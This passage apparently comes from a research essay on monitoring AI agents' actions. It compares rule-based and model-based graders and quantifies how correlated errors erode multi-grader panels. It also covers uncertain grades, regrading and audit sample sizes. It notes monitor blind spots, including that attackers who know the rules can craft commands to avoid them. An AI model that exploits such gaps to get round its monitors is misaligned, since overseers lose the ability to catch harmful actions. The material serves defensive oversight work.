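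*Owner-Harm* (2026) compared a rule-based system with a monitor that also assessed what an action meant in context. The two agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls over 11 days. But the monitor flagged 157 actions that the rules had passed. In most of these, an agent read information and then sent it somewhere, and whether that was harmful depended on the recipient. The monitor also wrongly blocked four actions.

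The monitor's developer, who knew the monitor's decisions, checked a sample of the 157 and judged them to be real misses. An independent reviewer might have disagreed about some. Even so, the example shows that an action type such as "send a message" can include both harmless and harmful actions.

Narrower types can capture some of this context. For example, a rule could grade a deletion LOW if it is in a temporary folder that the agent created during the current task, and HIGH otherwise. But each extra condition makes the rules harder to maintain, and some harmful actions will still fit a type that looks safe.

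### Using several graders

If graders make independent errors, combining them can prevent many misses. Suppose three reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions and block 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode's two-stage review. The chance that at least two of the three miss a dangerous action is:

3 × 0.17² × 0.83 + 0.17³ = 7.7%

If one objection is enough to stop an action, the system misses only what all three miss, which is 0.17³, or 0.5%. But any of the three can also block a harmless action, so the false-block rate roughly triples, to 1.2%.

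Shared errors reduce these gains. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the chance of two equally accurate reviewers both missing an action rises in a straight line with the correlation between their errors. With miss rate p and correlation ρ, it is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions, the share that both miss rises from 2.9% when their errors are unrelated to 17% when their errors are identical. The result for three reviewers depends on how they share their errors. The table below assumes that all three miss some of the same dangerous actions and make their other misses independently. It treats false blocks the same way.

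| When the system stops an action | Missed, independent errors | Missed, correlation of 0.4 | False blocks, independent errors | False blocks, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects (no others) | 17% | 17% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| At least two of three object | 7.7% | 10.3% | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| At least one of three objects | 0.5% | 7.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

A correlation of 0.4 between two models' errors is realistic. In Yang's test, two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the actions that a system should block. Both models missed the same 5.2% of these actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43.

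*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly models' errors were correlated when they chose the better of two answers. Two small models that differed only in a random setting used during training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Models from different companies also made correlated errors, with an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Some of that correlation may come from wrong reference answers, because accurate models would all appear to make the same mistake on a mislabelled case.

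Larger panels add little reliability. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. By the formula given earlier, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

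Running one model repeatedly and taking a vote may help even less. In *ALLMTS*, the model working alone was wrong on all ten runs for 12 of the 50 cases, so voting could not have corrected those cases. It could help only with the ten cases where the model's answer varied.

Combining different kinds of grader looks more promising. Yang's rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the Claude models missed 10.5%, but both missed only 1.3%. That is close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The combination will be weaker where the rules don't cover the relevant harms, and an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that avoids them. Yang's examples didn't include attackers who adapted to the graders.

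### An uncertain level, and regrading

A grader that must choose LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH can give a confident grade that doesn't show a fact was missing. *ALLMTS* treats any symptom the nurse's note doesn't mention as absent. In the 40-case test by Heerschap and colleagues, simulated patients answered "no" when the rule-based tool asked about a symptom missing from their record, so the tool couldn't distinguish a patient without chest pain from one whose record didn't mention it.

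An "uncertain" level could prompt the system to look for the missing fact. *ALLMTS* describes a version of its system, still in development, that can ask the caller a question or hand the case to a nurse. An agent could often find the answer itself, for example by listing a folder's contents or checking for a backup before deleting anything. It would need to ask a person only if the check didn't resolve the uncertainty.

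Sending every uncertain case straight to a person works only if that person pays attention. In Yang's test, one judge allowed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions and asked for human review of another 47. Its miss rate is 1.4% if people stop all 47 and 9.8% if they approve them all. If people stopped only 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's study, it would be about 8.7%. Developers also need to count how often a grader marks harmless actions "uncertain", since a grader that marked every action that way would never be counted as missing a danger.

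Some grades become wrong because the facts change, which is why hospitals re-assess waiting patients. An agent's action can also become more dangerous after it is graded. For example, a reviewer might approve deleting a folder of temporary files, and the user might then move original documents into it before the command runs. The system could record the facts behind each grade, such as the folder's contents, and grade the action again if any of them change.

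Regrading works only if the grader uses the new facts, which the models tested by Srirag and colleagues mostly failed to do. They relied on the opening of the conversation, which is partly reasonable because the first two ESI steps depend on the main complaint and initial vital signs, but clinicians did much better. Giving the grader only the action and the current facts in a fresh conversation might help, and might also reduce self-attribution bias. But this could remove evidence of what the user had authorised, so the system would need to pass that on separately.

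### Auditing the errors that change the response

An overall accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. Heerschap and colleagues counted a grade as acceptable if it was correct or one level too urgent, and 86% of the prompted model's grades met that standard. The share graded too low was much higher for some patients than for others:

| Patients | Prompted model graded too low | Rule-based tool graded too low |
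|---|---|---|
| All 10,030 | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Injuries | 14.2% | 48.6% |
| Sudden neurological problems | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Reference level 1 | 67.1% | 85.1% |

If a hospital called a special team only for level 1 patients, the prompted model would miss two-thirds of those who needed it. An audit of an agent should likewise report how many actions are graded on the wrong side of each threshold that changes the response. It should also report results separately for each type of harm, such as deleting data, leaking secrets or spending money, because good results on one type can hide frequent misses on another.

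An audit needs many dangerous cases to show that a grader's miss rate is low. If the true miss rate is m, the grader's chance of catching all n independent cases is (1 − m)^n. With a miss rate of 5%, that chance is 4.8% for 59 cases and slightly above 5% for 58, so an auditor who finds no misses needs at least 59 dangerous cases to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 cases, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

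If the grader misses one case, the first requirement rises from 59 cases to 93. An auditor who wants the same assurance for each of six types of harm needs 59 cases of each type, or 354 in total, even if the grader misses none. Fifty-nine copies of one command with different file names aren't independent cases, because a grader that misses one version will probably miss the others. Developers should keep the audit cases separate from the ones they use to improve the grader.

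Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, a person would have to review about 59,000 actions to find 59 dangerous ones, and would have to recognise every one. Planted test cases take much less work, but they may be easier to recognise than real dangers, so auditors also need to check some of the actions that the system allowed.

Auditors can check a larger share of the actions graded just below the level that requires approval, as long as they weight their findings to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a system asks for approval only for HIGH actions, and runs 9,000 actions graded LOW and 900 graded MEDIUM without asking. Auditors check a random 1% of the LOW actions and find one that was dangerous, then check 20% of the MEDIUM actions and find six. Each dangerous action found represents about 100 in the LOW group and about five in the MEDIUM group,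 so the estimate is 100 dangerous LOW actions and 30 dangerous MEDIUM ones. The LOW estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case, so the auditors should check more LOW actions before deciding which group contains more dangerous actions.
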